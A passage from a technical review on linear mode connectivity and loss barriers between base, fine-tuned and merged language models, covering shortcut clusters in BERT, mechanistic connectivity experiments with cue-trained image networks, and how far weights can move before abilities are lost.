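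$$W_i(\alpha) = \alpha W_i^{\text{base}} + (1-\alpha)W_i^{\text{variant}},$$

with α going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At each step he computed the next-token loss on 24 passages of 512 tokens from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. In one version of the test he changed a single block and left the rest of the network at the variant's values. In the other he changed all the blocks together.

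| Variant, compared with its base model | Largest rise, one block changed (nats) | Largest rise, all blocks changed (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.0000 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 0.0004 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 0.0016 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 0.0062 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | 2.76 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.52 | 7.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 9.09 | 6.73 |

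For the first four models, the worst single-block change was 0.0062 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 0.6%. The median over all 120 blocks was 0.0000. When Wang changed all the blocks together, the loss fell steadily from the instruct end to the base end, where it was 0.04 to 0.09 nats lower. Because the loss only falls along this path, it can't exceed the weighted average of the endpoint losses by more than the difference between them, so any barrier is below 0.09 nats.

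This is good evidence that ordinary instruction tuning leaves a model linearly connected to its base, at least for loss on Wikipedia text. It is weaker evidence about instruction following, which Wang did not measure along the path.

### Is the rise for the Coder and Math models a barrier?

Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math went through continued pretraining on large specialised corpora, and the loss on their paths rose by 6.7 and 7.8 nats. Wang subtracts only the loss at the variant end, so these numbers are not barriers as defined earlier. If the loss rose linearly from the variant end to the base end, his measure would give the full rise, but the barrier would be zero.

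Wang writes that the loss rises "from variant to base", which suggests that the peak may be at or near the base end, but he gives no values for the middle of the path. For Llama-3.2-1B, he reports a loss of 3.22 nats at the instruct end and 5.91 at the base end. The difference of 2.69 matches the reported peak up to rounding, so for that model the reported figure is a difference between the endpoints.

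A loss of 5.91 nats is a perplexity of about 370, which is implausibly high for a working base model on Wikipedia text. A likely explanation is that the "base end" of the path isn't the base model. Wang describes averaging the transformer blocks but does not mention the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, or the output layer, which turns vectors into predictions. If those layers kept the variant's values, the path ended at a hybrid of base blocks and variant outer layers. The pattern across blocks fits this explanation. In Llama-3.2-1B, changing only the last block, next to the output layer, raised the loss by 2.76 nats, while the paths for blocks 2 to 14 were flat. In Coder and Math, the worst block was the first one, next to the embedding layer.

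Each single-block path ends at a hybrid, which is the variant with one of its blocks replaced by the base model's. The 9.09 nats for Coder therefore show that its first block is not interchangeable with the base model's, but they do not measure a barrier between two trained models.

Differences in configuration could also contribute. A transformer's output depends on settings other than its weights, such as how fast its rotary position encoding turns with position. If the base and the variant used different settings, the base weights would give a high loss in the variant's network even if they gave a low loss in their own. Wang lists configurations for eight base and instruct pairs, but not for Coder or Math. Wang's paper is also inconsistent about the experiment, since its discussion section still describes measuring loss along paths as future work.

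Separately, *Task Vector Descent* (Baumann, Hübotter et al., 2026) reports severe performance barriers when interpolating between Qwen2.5 base models and their Coder descendants. A barrier between Qwen2.5 and Coder is therefore likely, but 6.7 nats should not be quoted as its height. In the same paper, accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) remained well behaved when interpolating between SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct and checkpoints from a long SFT run on maths problems.

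### Continued pretraining can leave models connected

Continued pretraining does not always have this effect. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) started from OLMo 2, an open family of language models, and continued pretraining copies of the same checkpoint on mathematics, code, instructions or general text. They trained each copy on 20 billion tokens for the models with 1 and 7 billion weights, and on 10 billion for the model with 13 billion. They then averaged the weights of pairs of copies, varying the proportions in steps of 0.1.

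They plotted each averaged model's score in one domain against its score in the other. If one endpoint scores 40 on maths and 20 on reading, and the other scores 10 and 50, a midpoint model on the straight line between those results would score 25 and 35. A model scoring 20 and 30 would fall below the line, and one scoring 30 and 40 would fall above it.

| Model size | Original pretraining | Averaged models relative to the line |
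|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 20 billion tokens | Below |
| 1 billion weights | 400 billion tokens | About on it |
| 1 billion weights | 4 trillion tokens | Slightly above |
| 7 billion weights | 4 trillion tokens | Clearly above |
| 13 billion weights | 5 trillion tokens | Clearly above |

This extends Qin and colleagues' result on pretraining to larger models and much longer training. The 1- and 7-billion-weight models trained on 4 trillion tokens also suggest that size helps independently of the amount of pretraining. However, as the amount of pretraining changes, so does the relative length of the later training. Continued pretraining was as long as the original pretraining in the first row, but only 0.5% as long in the third. The improvement could come from a better starting point, a relatively smaller move away from it, or both.

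The same ratio may help explain why these results differ from those for Coder. Borodin and colleagues continued pretraining briefly, starting at the original run's low final learning rate and reducing it to zero, while Baumann and colleagues describe the training that turned Qwen2.5 into Coder as adaptation at the scale of pretraining.

At every model size and pretraining length, the averaged models did worse than a model trained directly on a mixture of the two datasets, so a result above the line doesn't mean that averaging is the best way to combine two domains. These results are benchmark scores, so a dip below the line is not directly comparable with a barrier in nats.

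### Paths between different training objectives

In *Diffract*, the data differed and the objective stayed the same. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, did roughly the reverse. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with LoRA on maths solutions written in advance by a larger model, using six objectives. Four of them matter for the paths here:

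- SFT imitates every solution.
- RIFT weights solutions by their reward.
- Offline GRPO weights each solution by how its reward compares with the average for the same problem.
- DPO trains on pairs of solutions and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.

Nikolich and colleagues measured the loss on the correct final answer, placed immediately after the question, at points along the lines between pairs of trained models. This loss rose steadily from 2.06 nats at SFT to 4.93 at offline GRPO, and fell steadily from there to 2.25 at RIFT. They conclude that these models share a basin, even though the weight changes of SFT and offline GRPO point in noticeably different directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.74).

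From RIFT to DPO, they report a "sharp non-monotonic barrier", with losses of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64. But these three values only rise, and 8.64 is the loss of the DPO model. If 3.82 is the loss at the midpoint, as their wording suggests, and RIFT's loss is the 2.25 reported for the other path, the midpoint is about 1.6 nats below the average of the two ends. If instead 3.82 is RIFT's loss and 7.06 is the loss at the midpoint, there is a barrier of at least 0.8 nats. The published numbers are not enough to tell which reading is right.

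The metric itself, which Nikolich and colleagues call length-sensitive, is a larger problem. The DPO model writes much longer solutions, with a median of 5,100 characters on competition problems that it solved, against 1,100 for the comparison. It therefore gives a low probability to an answer that appears with no reasoning before it. DPO had the worst loss on this metric but the highest accuracy of the six methods on GSM8K, at 93.5%, compared with 87% to 88% for the others.

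DPO also changed the weights about 13 times less than SFT did, and its accuracy was close to the original model's 94.0%. The line from RIFT to DPO is therefore nearly a line from RIFT back to the original model, and the high loss at the DPO end may mostly reflect that model's tendency to reason before answering. DPO also used a learning rate ten times lower and about 40 times fewer training rows, so even a confirmed barrier could not be attributed to the objective alone.

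### Averaging models trained with reinforcement learning

In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic answer checks. They averaged pairs of public models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared each averaged model's accuracy with the mean accuracy of its two parents.

| Pair | GSM8K: parents' mean → averaged model | MATH: parents' mean → averaged model |
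|---|---|---|
| RL: MATH-RL and Oat-Zero | 89.1% → 82.4% | 76.3% → 63.0% |
| RL: MATH-RL and GPG | 85.8% → 83.0% | 75.1% → 63.3% |
| RL: Oat-Zero and GPG | 87.5% → 78.4% | 78.8% → 60.8% |
| SFT: Aryabhata and Satori | 86.5% → 94.2% | 58.5% → 71.9% |

All three averaged RL models scored below the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which got 86.0% on GSM8K and 71.5% on MATH. RL leaves most stored weights unchanged, and the changes from two RL runs were nearly perpendicular, so plain averaging roughly halves each run's changes. Halving alone should produce a score below the RL models that were averaged but above the original. The drop below the original is therefore more surprising, and it suggests that the two halved changes interfere with each other.

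Perpendicular weight changes don't have to produce a loss barrier, although Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to sparse RL changes spreading out in nearly perpendicular directions. Nikolich and colleagues trained the same objective from two random seeds, and the weight changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. The loss at the midpoint between the two models rose by just 0.004 nats.

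The RL and SFT results are also hard to compare because different groups trained these public models with different data and algorithms, and there was only one SFT pair at each size. The 7B SFT pair's large gain on MATH is partly due to one weak parent, which scored 45.5%, and the averaged model was only slightly better than the stronger parent. In the 1.5B SFT pair, averaging lowered MATH accuracy by 3.7 percentage points relative to the parents' mean. The averaged models from two of the 1.5B RL pairs have identical scores to two decimal places on both benchmarks, which looks like a reporting error.

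The drop in accuracy matters to anyone who wants to average such models. Wu and colleagues measured the accuracy of averaged models, not the loss along the paths, so it is unknown whether the drop reflects a barrier in loss. Nikolich and colleagues also trained two online RL models, but they report path losses only for the offline methods.

### A straight line in LoRA weights is not straight in the full weights

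In *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA several times on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Along straight lines between independently trained solutions, the training loss peaked about halfway. The peaks were lower along curves trained to connect the same solutions, and nearly absent along curves whose endpoints could also move during training.

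At first sight this contradicts the near-zero barrier between Nikolich and colleagues' two seeds. But the two teams averaged different things. Nikolich and colleagues averaged the weight changes themselves. Dold and colleagues averaged the two LoRA factors separately and then multiplied them. For two solutions with weight changes A₁B₁ and A₂B₂, their midpoint is

$$\frac{A_1+A_2}{2}\cdot\frac{B_1+B_2}{2} = \frac14\big(A_1B_1 + A_2B_2 + A_1B_2 + A_2B_1\big).$$

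Halfway along a straight line in the full weights, the weight change is ½(A₁B₁ + A₂B₂). Averaging the LoRA factors instead keeps only a quarter of each weight change, rather than half, and adds two cross terms that were not trained in either run. In an extreme case, the factors (A, B) and (−A, −B) produce the same weight change, but each factor averages to zero, so the midpoint is the pretrained model. The resulting barrier comes entirely from how LoRA parameterizes the weight change, since both ends are the same network.

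This probably explains part of the peaks, but Dold and colleagues also used a much higher learning rate and different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The peaks on test data also differed between datasets. In an earlier version of the method, the team tried pushing the points that shape a curve apart in weight space. Greater distance between these points did not correlate strongly with more varied predictions from the models, and it often moved the curve into regions of higher loss.

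### What decides whether the path stays low

A shared starting point has the clearest support as a condition for connectivity, provided that it covers all the weights being trained. When Qin and colleagues changed only the starting weights of their adapters, connectivity got worse. But a shared starting point isn't sufficient, because a loss barrier appears to separate Qwen2.5-Coder from the Qwen2.5 base it was trained from.

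The amount of later training best explains that case. Models remained connected after long SFT runs but not after adaptation on the scale of pretraining. In the OLMo models, averaging worked better when the later training was short relative to the original pretraining. These comparisons do not identify the point at which connectivity fails, or separate the effect of the number of training steps from that of the learning rate.

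The evidence that the objective itself has an effect is weaker. The DPO path result relies on an unsuitable metric and an unmatched learning rate, and the RL merge results rely on unmatched public models. A more direct test would train two RL models from the same base, changing only the random seed, and do the same for two SFT models. It would then measure both accuracy and the loss on a fixed set of full solutions along the line between the models in each pair.

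## What a barrier says about how two models generalise

Two models can get the same score on ordinary test examples by following different rules. One image classifier might recognise cows by their shape and another by the grass behind them, and their accuracy will match as long as every cow in the test set stands on grass. Two research groups proposed that a barrier in the loss landscape separates models that rely on different rules. If that is right, a developer could find out whether two models work differently by averaging their weights and checking whether the loss rises, without knowing which shortcut to look for.

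### One hundred BERT runs that differ only in their seed

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared 100 copies of BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI, the sentence-inference dataset. McCoy and colleagues turned each copy into a classifier by adding a small, randomly initialised output layer, called a head, and fine-tuning the whole network. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the head's starting weights and the order of the training data.

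The copies' ordinary test scores were almost the same, so Juneja and colleagues used a diagnostic set called HANS to find out which rule each one followed. "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat", but the two sentences share most of their words, so a model that equates shared words with implication gets this pair wrong. HANS covers three such shortcuts. A model may label a sentence as following from another because the sentence reuses the other's words in any order (lexical overlap), copies an unbroken run of them (subsequence), or copies a complete grammatical unit (constituent). The tests use examples where the correct answer is "does not follow", so a model that always takes the shortcut scores 0% and random guessing scores 50%.

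The team took the five best and five worst models on lexical overlap and measured the MNLI loss along the linear paths between them. Paths between two good models or two bad ones had no barrier, but paths between a good model and a bad one did. All ten models started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples, so these barriers were a counterexample to the pattern Neyshabur and colleagues found in image classifiers. The barriers probably don't come from reordered neurons, since an alignment algorithm found no reordering that improved the match.

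The barrier between mixed pairs appeared in the MNLI loss but not in the HANS loss. On curved paths that the team trained to keep the MNLI loss nearly constant, the HANS loss peaked partway along. The same two models can therefore be connected on one dataset and disconnected on another.

### The convexity gap

The usual barrier formula compares each point on a path only with the two ends, so it can miss a bump in the middle. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 1.0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.4 and 1.0. The weighted average of the ends is 1.0 everywhere and no point exceeds it, so the barrier is zero. But between the second and fourth points the loss rises by 0.3 and falls again. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap as the highest barrier on any stretch of the path:

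$$\text{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{0\le\gamma,\beta\le1} B\big(\gamma\theta_A+(1-\gamma)\theta_B,\ \beta\theta_A+(1-\beta)\theta_B\big),$$

where B is the barrier as defined earlier. In the example the convexity gap is 0.3. (Despite the name, this isn't the drop below the average endpoint loss in the earlier two-class example.) It costs no more to measure than the barrier, because the same losses serve for every stretch. The team evaluated 512 examples at steps of one tenth along each path.

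They then treated the convexity gap as a distance between models and applied spectral clustering to group models with small gaps between them. The clustering used only the loss on ordinary examples. Afterwards they compared the groups' scores on the diagnostic sets.

They repeated the experiment on two other tasks. In QQP, a model decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. The diagnostic set for this task was PAWS, whose question pairs have scrambled word order that may change the meaning. In CoLA, a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and the diagnostic set was sentences from linguistics papers that the training data did not cover. In the table, a perfect F1 score or Matthews correlation is 1.

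| Fine-tuning task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary examples (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS lexical overlap (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | Ordinary examples (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | PAWS (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | Ordinary examples (Matthews correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | Sentences from other papers (Matthews correlation) | 0.537 | 0.576 |

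The strongest result is on MNLI, where all 12 models in the smaller cluster scored at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on HANS lexical overlap. On CoLA, the smaller cluster was a single model out of 48, and it did better than the rest on unfamiliar sentences. A barrier can therefore show that a model is different without showing which side of the barrier generalises better.

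If 12 of 100 models are in a second basin, two randomly chosen models are in different basins only 21% of the time. For CoLA the figure is 4%. An experiment that trains one or two pairs and finds no barrier could therefore easily have missed such a split.

### How much the clusters explain

Even the better MNLI cluster averaged only 30% on HANS, which is worse than guessing, so most of its members still followed the lexical-overlap shortcut most of the time. Models in both basins relied on the shortcut, but to different degrees. Juneja and colleagues describe the larger cluster as aware of syntax and the smaller one as treating a sentence as a bag of words, though the second label is only approximate. They base this description partly on the constituent examples, on which the smaller cluster tended to do better, as one would expect of models that don't notice grammatical units. But a pure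 word-overlap rule should fail on those examples too, because every word of a copied constituent also appears in the first sentence.

The clusters also differed on ordinary examples. On MNLI, this difference was 2.5 standard deviations of the larger cluster, compared with 1.9 on HANS, although the clusters overlapped less on HANS. On QQP, the ordinary scores differed by 7 standard deviations and the PAWS scores by 2.4. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that PAWS may not capture what separates the QQP basins. They also used the same validation examples to measure the convexity gaps and the ordinary scores, which makes the link between them harder to interpret.

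Euclidean distance between the weights also produced clusters, which predicted HANS scores about as clearly as those from the convexity gap. The original barrier formula produced weaker clusters, with a correlation of −0.49 between a model's position relative to the two clusters and its HANS score. With the convexity gap, the correlation was −0.65 on only 256 examples and stronger on the full 512. If distance works as well as the convexity gap, the loss along the path may not be what makes the gap predictive. The team checked whether the gap was just another measure of distance and found that distance rose faster with the gap inside clusters than between them, though without a sharp division. They leave open the possibility that distance is the property most closely tied to a model's strategy.

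Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that distance and barrier height were strongly correlated in some settings but not in general, which gives some reason to treat them separately.

Sharpness did much worse and was a poor predictor of HANS scores, so the barriers do not simply reflect sharper minima among the shortcut models. Juneja and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest relative rise in loss they could produce by moving the weights within a tiny box around the solution.

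The random head probably accounts for part of the split. When the team trained the head alone first and then fine-tuned the whole network, the convexity gaps shrank and the strong clustering disappeared. Training only the head is a convex problem, so every run reaches roughly the same head before the rest of the network starts to change. This fits the earlier finding that a shared starting point has to include all the weights being trained. Current language models usually answer through their existing output layer, which removes this source of variation.

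### Clusters that trap later training

Juneja and colleagues clustered the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning to test whether models in the worse basin just needed more training. Shortcut models near the boundary between the clusters tended to drift into the better one. Models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre and further from the other models.

So the basins tended to trap the runs that were already well inside them. If this holds more widely, a developer could measure convexity gaps early in fine-tuning and stop the runs that are likely to end up relying on a shortcut. The gaps in training loss also predicted HANS scores, so the measurement wouldn't require held-out data. However, the QQP runs lasted only three passes through the data, and a longer run or a higher learning rate might let a model leave a basin that seemed to trap it.

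### Mechanisms as sets of invariances

BERT's shortcuts came from natural data, so nobody controlled which rule each model learned. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) built image datasets that let them control this, and defined exactly what it means for two models to use the same mechanism.

They assume that every input has a list of independent attributes, such as an object's shape and its background. A model is invariant to attribute i if setting that attribute to random values leaves its loss unchanged:

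$$L(\theta; D) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[L(\theta; D_{i\leftarrow\alpha})\big],$$

where D is the dataset and D_{i←α} is the same dataset with attribute i set to α. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same attributes. A model that looks only at shape is invariant to background, and one that looks only at background is invariant to shape, so the two are dissimilar even if both score 95% on ordinary photographs.

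This definition is easy to test but coarse. It covers only the attributes that someone thought to vary, and the result for each is yes or no, so a model that loses one percentage point when the background changes and a model that loses sixty are both "not invariant".

For their main experiments, Lubana and colleagues added a box of 3 by 3 pixels to each CIFAR-10 photograph, in a position determined by the object's class. Networks learn this artificial cue more readily than the object because it is simpler. They could then test each model on four versions of the images: without the box, with the box in the correct position, with the box in a random position, and with the correct box on a photograph of something else.

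They trained one ResNet-18 on images with boxes and another on images without. The first depended on the box and the second ignored it. Using the same kind of trained curve as Garipov and colleagues, they found low-loss paths with a single bend between the two networks. The straight path had a barrier, even after they reordered the neurons to match. A curve that kept the loss low on one version of the images did not keep it low on the others. Building on earlier theory, they also proved that some low-loss path always exists between dissimilar solutions if the network has enough spare neurons, so only the absence of a straight low-loss path could be informative.

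### A conjecture, not a theorem

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two solutions cannot be linearly connected, even after allowing for the symmetries of the architecture, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. They write in their abstract that they "demonstrate" this, but their support is experimental, and nobody has proved it for realistic networks.

The condition about symmetries is essential because the toy networks with weights (4, 0.5) and (0.5, 4) compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. Lubana and colleagues allowed only for reordered neurons, arguing that ordinary training rarely produces other kinds of equivalent copies. That is harder to assume after the later work on aligning transformers, which required a wider family of transformations.

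The search for a reordering of neurons can also fail when a suitable one exists. Lubana and colleagues used an algorithm from *Git Re-Basin*, and *BUMP* (2026) notes that those algorithms initially worked only for networks that had layer normalisation and were 16 to 32 times wider than the standard design. A barrier between two independently trained networks is therefore weak evidence that they use different mechanisms. A barrier between two fine-tuned copies of one model is better evidence, because the copies mostly keep their neurons in the same order.

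An appendix gives a theorem for a simple case that is the converse of the conjecture, though it presents the theorem as a proof of the conjecture itself. If two networks rely on attributes of different complexity, no reordering of their neurons can connect them linearly. An attribute's complexity is the number of straight pieces needed to separate the classes using it. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, whose output is the average of those neurons, and assumes that both solutions have zero loss.

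For a single training input, the total input to each hidden neuron changes at a constant rate as the weights move along the straight line. The neuron's output is therefore either a straight line or a line with one upward kink where the neuron switches on or off. The network's output is an average of the neurons' outputs, so the kinks can't cancel. If the loss stays at zero, the network's output can't change, so there can be no kinks. Each neuron must therefore be active at both ends of the line or inactive at both.

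Connected networks in this setting therefore have the same neurons active on every training input. The second step is the claim that attributes of different complexity produce different patterns of activity, because a neuron's chance of being active depends on the complexity. Lubana and colleagues assert this dependence without deriving it. The first step also depends on the output being a plain average. Ordinary networks have both positive and negative output weights, so an upward kink from one neuron could cancel a downward kink from another.

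One corollary favours the conjecture, but it relies on the invalid inference that if two networks have the same share of neurons active, some reordering should connect them. Suppose the first network has one neuron that is active on inputs 1 and 2 and one that is never active, while the second has one neuron active only on input 1 and one active only on input 2. Half the neurons are active on each input in both networks, but no reordering makes the patterns match. So the conjecture remains unproved even in the simple case.

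### Creating a barrier on purpose

If barriers separate different mechanisms, pushing a model across one should change how it works. Lubana and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, connectivity-based fine-tuning. It starts from a model θ_C that relies on a cue, and it needs both the original images and a small set of clean images without the cue. The loss has three parts:

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_t\big|1 - L_{\text{cue}}\big((1-t)\theta+t\theta_C\big)\big| + \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\bar r_k^{\,\text{cue}}-\bar r_k^{\,\text{clean}}\big\|^2.$$

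The first part rewards correct answers on clean images. The second picks a point on the straight line back to the original model, usually near the middle, and creates a barrier by pushing the loss on cue images there towards 1. The third pulls together the model's average internal representations of each class for images with and without the cue. Here r̄_k is the average for class k, and K is the number of classes.

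They trained ResNet-18 networks on 47,500 images, a fixed share of which carried the cue, and then fine-tuned them on 2,500 clean ones. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 70% of the initial training images had the box. A model that ignores the box would score the same in the first three columns and about 10%, the rate for random guessing, in the last.

| Method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Correct box, wrong photograph |
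|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | 74.9 | 98.8 | 16.3 | 91.1 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 70.9 | 95.8 | 29.9 | 65.8 |
| Last layer first, then the whole network | 69.6 | 87.3 | 18.7 | 72.5 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| The same without the barrier term | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
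| The same without the representation term | 72.9 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 8.3 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the models did well on clean images, so a developer who tested only those would conclude that fine-tuning had worked. But when the box and the photograph disagreed, the models still followed the box 79% to 91% of the time. Connectivity-based fine-tuning almost eliminated this and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than three percentage points.

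On CIFAR-10, however, most of the effect did not require the barrier term. Without it, the model still scored 72% with a random box, and it followed a box on the wrong photograph only 19% of the time. The barrier term mattered much more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so random guessing is right 1% of the time, and a box whose colour also carries information. Without the term, the model followed the cue on 89% of mismatched images. With it, the model did so on 21%, a large improvement but still well short of ignoring the cue.

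A barrier also doesn't determine what the new mechanism will be. In a third dataset, the cue was a picture of a piece of clothing attached to the photograph. Without the representation term, accuracy was 75% with no clothing picture but fell to 28% when the correct one was attached. Lubana and colleagues explain this as the model learning to use the cue in reverse. But accuracy was about as low (25%) with a random clothing picture, so the model may instead have become easy to disrupt. Under either explanation, the model had crossed a barrier without learning to ignore the cue.

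### No barrier does not mean the same mechanism

The conjecture is that a barrier between two models implies that they use different mechanisms. It doesn't follow that two models with no barrier between them use the same mechanism. So finding no barrier between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version doesn't show that fine-tuning left the model's shortcuts in place, which is the conclusion people who study fine-tuning usually want to draw.

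| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A barrier that no symmetry can remove implies different mechanisms | Conjectured, with support from experiments |
| No barrier implies the same mechanism | False in general, but it held in some fine-tuning experiments |
| Mechanisms of different complexity imply a barrier | Argued for a one-layer network, with an assumed step |

The second claim has a simple counterexample. Let a model predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ describes the object's shape and x₂ is a cue, and suppose both always equal the correct answer in the training data. A model with weights (1, 0) uses only the shape, and one with weights (0, 1) uses only the cue. Every weighted average of the two also predicts perfectly on this data, so the path between them is flat at zero loss even though their mechanisms are entirely different.

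If the cue is reversed, so that x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 and the correct answer is 1, the shape model has a squared error of 0 and the cue model has an error of 4. At a point with a share λ of the shape model, the error is 4(1 − λ)², which falls smoothly from the cue model to the shape model and never exceeds the weighted average of their errors. Measuring the barrier on the reversed data would therefore also miss the difference between the models. Comparing their losses on that data shows the difference without requiring a path between them.

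This matters beyond linear models because the earlier argument from near-linearity applies to every dataset, however much the outputs change. Where near-linearity holds, we can't tell from the absence of a barrier which rule the network follows.

The best support for the second claim comes from another experiment by Lubana and colleagues, who fine-tuned cue-trained networks on clean images for 100 passes at several learning rates. After fine-tuning at small or medium learning rates, the network was generally still connected to the original on images with the cue, and it responded to altered images much as before. After fine-tuning at a large learning rate, there was a barrier between the two, and the network had stopped relying on the cue. A barrier also appeared, even at small learning rates, when the cue had predicted the class perfectly in the original training. Those networks had learned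 nothing about the objects, so they had to change mechanism to fit the clean images.

In these experiments, connectivity and mechanism changed together. This may be because the cue was much simpler than the objects, which is the situation the theorem describes. But natural shortcuts may not be so much simpler than the intended rule, and Lubana and colleagues accept that dissimilar models can be connected if their mechanisms are similarly complex, though they consider this unlikely in practice. The learning rate also affects how far the weights move and how much the model changes, so it could produce the correlation without any direct link between connectivity and mechanism.

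The BERT results count against the second claim. Within the larger MNLI cluster, HANS scores had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points around a mean of 30%, so models in the same basin could differ widely in how often they took the shortcut. Kwok and colleagues also cite Lion and colleagues (2024), who found that models from a single basin can be as diverse as models from several.

Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026) still use this inference in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*. They trained LoRA adapters for models with 8 to 9 billion weights, one in English and one in each target language, and treated linear connectivity on a target-language test as evidence that the English adapter generalises to that language. Most pairs were connected for sentence inference and question answering, but not for maths.

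However, Lee and colleagues count a pair as connected only if there is no dip along the path and the English adapter also matches the target-language adapter's score. The second condition already shows that the English adapter works well in the target language, so it's unclear what the path adds. The maths result also rests on few pairs, because they kept only the languages in which the target-language adapter improved on the original model. That left one pair for Llama-3.1-8B, three for Qwen3-8B and none for Gemma 2.

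Two of those four pairs, Llama on Bengali and Qwen on Thai, had a barrier although their endpoint scores were similar. These resemble the mixed BERT pairs and are the cases where a barrier might reveal something that accuracy does not. Testing this would require a diagnostic set on which the two adapters give different answers. The barriers could also come partly from averaging the adapters' parameters instead of the full weight changes.

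Lee and colleagues also trained the English adapter on 500 maths examples in the target language, letting only a third of its layers change. Training either the early or the middle layers connected most of the pairs, while training the final layers had little effect. This suggests that a small part of the network can cause a barrier across the whole of it.

### Does longer pretraining leave fewer basins?

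Fine-tuning is path dependent if incidental details, such as the order of the data, change the kind of model it produces. One argument is that longer pretraining reduces this dependence. A briefly pretrained model has several half-developed features that could each solve the new task, and which one a run strengthens depends on chance. After long pretraining, one set of features is clearly the most useful, so every run uses it. The runs then end in the same basin and generalise in the same way.

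RoBERTa, the usual example, has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, with a slightly different objective and settings. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned copies of it on MNLI, they found no clear clusters, and the models did much better on HANS than the BERT models had. That fits the argument, but the convexity gaps between the RoBERTa models were about as large as those between the BERT models. Longer pretraining seems to have removed the division into two groups without making the landscape between runs smoother.

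This seems to conflict with Qin and colleagues' result that the drop in performance between fine-tuned RoBERTa copies vanished after a fairly short period of pretraining. But Qin and colleagues measured task performance at points along the line, while Juneja and colleagues measured the largest bump in loss on any stretch of it, which can be substantial even where accuracy barely changes.

Kwok and colleagues tested stability more directly. They copied a network, added a small amount of noise to one copy, and trained both on identical data in an identical order, so that any difference between the finished networks came from the noise. Early in training from random weights, changing a single weight could produce a barrier between them. Pretrained networks tolerated perturbations that were orders of magnitude larger. But the tolerance varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes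 reduced it in language models, which in their experiments included BERT and OLMo. This exception complicates the argument that pretraining steadily removes basins.

Work on larger models mostly suggests the opposite. An early version of the argument was that large language models would behave like BERT, because they see most of their training text only once and stop far from convergence. The 2026 interpolation results do not support that prediction. Models stayed connected to their base after ordinary instruction tuning, and averaging worked better for OLMo models that had been pretrained for longer. Baumann and colleagues also expect width and long training to favour connectivity in large pretrained models, but warn that this doesn't guarantee that any two fine-tuned versions can be merged safely. None of this work repeats the clustering experiment, which would need a diagnostic set and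 dozens of runs of one large model that differ only in their seed.

The last step of the argument, from one basin to one way of generalising, also depends on the unproved second claim. Even if that claim holds, all the runs might agree on a shortcut. After ordinary fine-tuning at small learning rates, Lubana and colleagues' cue-trained networks generally stayed connected to the original and kept following the box, so the outcome was predictable in this sense.

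## How far weights can move before abilities are lost

Researchers use a linear path to compare two trained solutions, but a developer may also want to know how far fine-tuning can move a single model's weights before the model loses abilities such as solving maths problems or refusing harmful requests. Some researchers estimate this from the curvature of the loss at the model's weights, while others alter copies of the model and run benchmarks on them. The two approaches can give very different answers.

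### Sharpness, stable regions and basins

At a minimum the slopes of the loss are zero, so for a small weight change δ the loss depends mainly on its second derivatives:

$$L(\theta+\delta) \approx L(\theta) + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta.$$

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue λ is the curvature in that direction, so moving a distance r along it raises the loss by ½λr². Sharpness usually means the largest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is 200, a move of 0.1 in the steepest direction raises the loss by 1. In a direction with curvature 0.02, the same move raises the loss by 0.0001.

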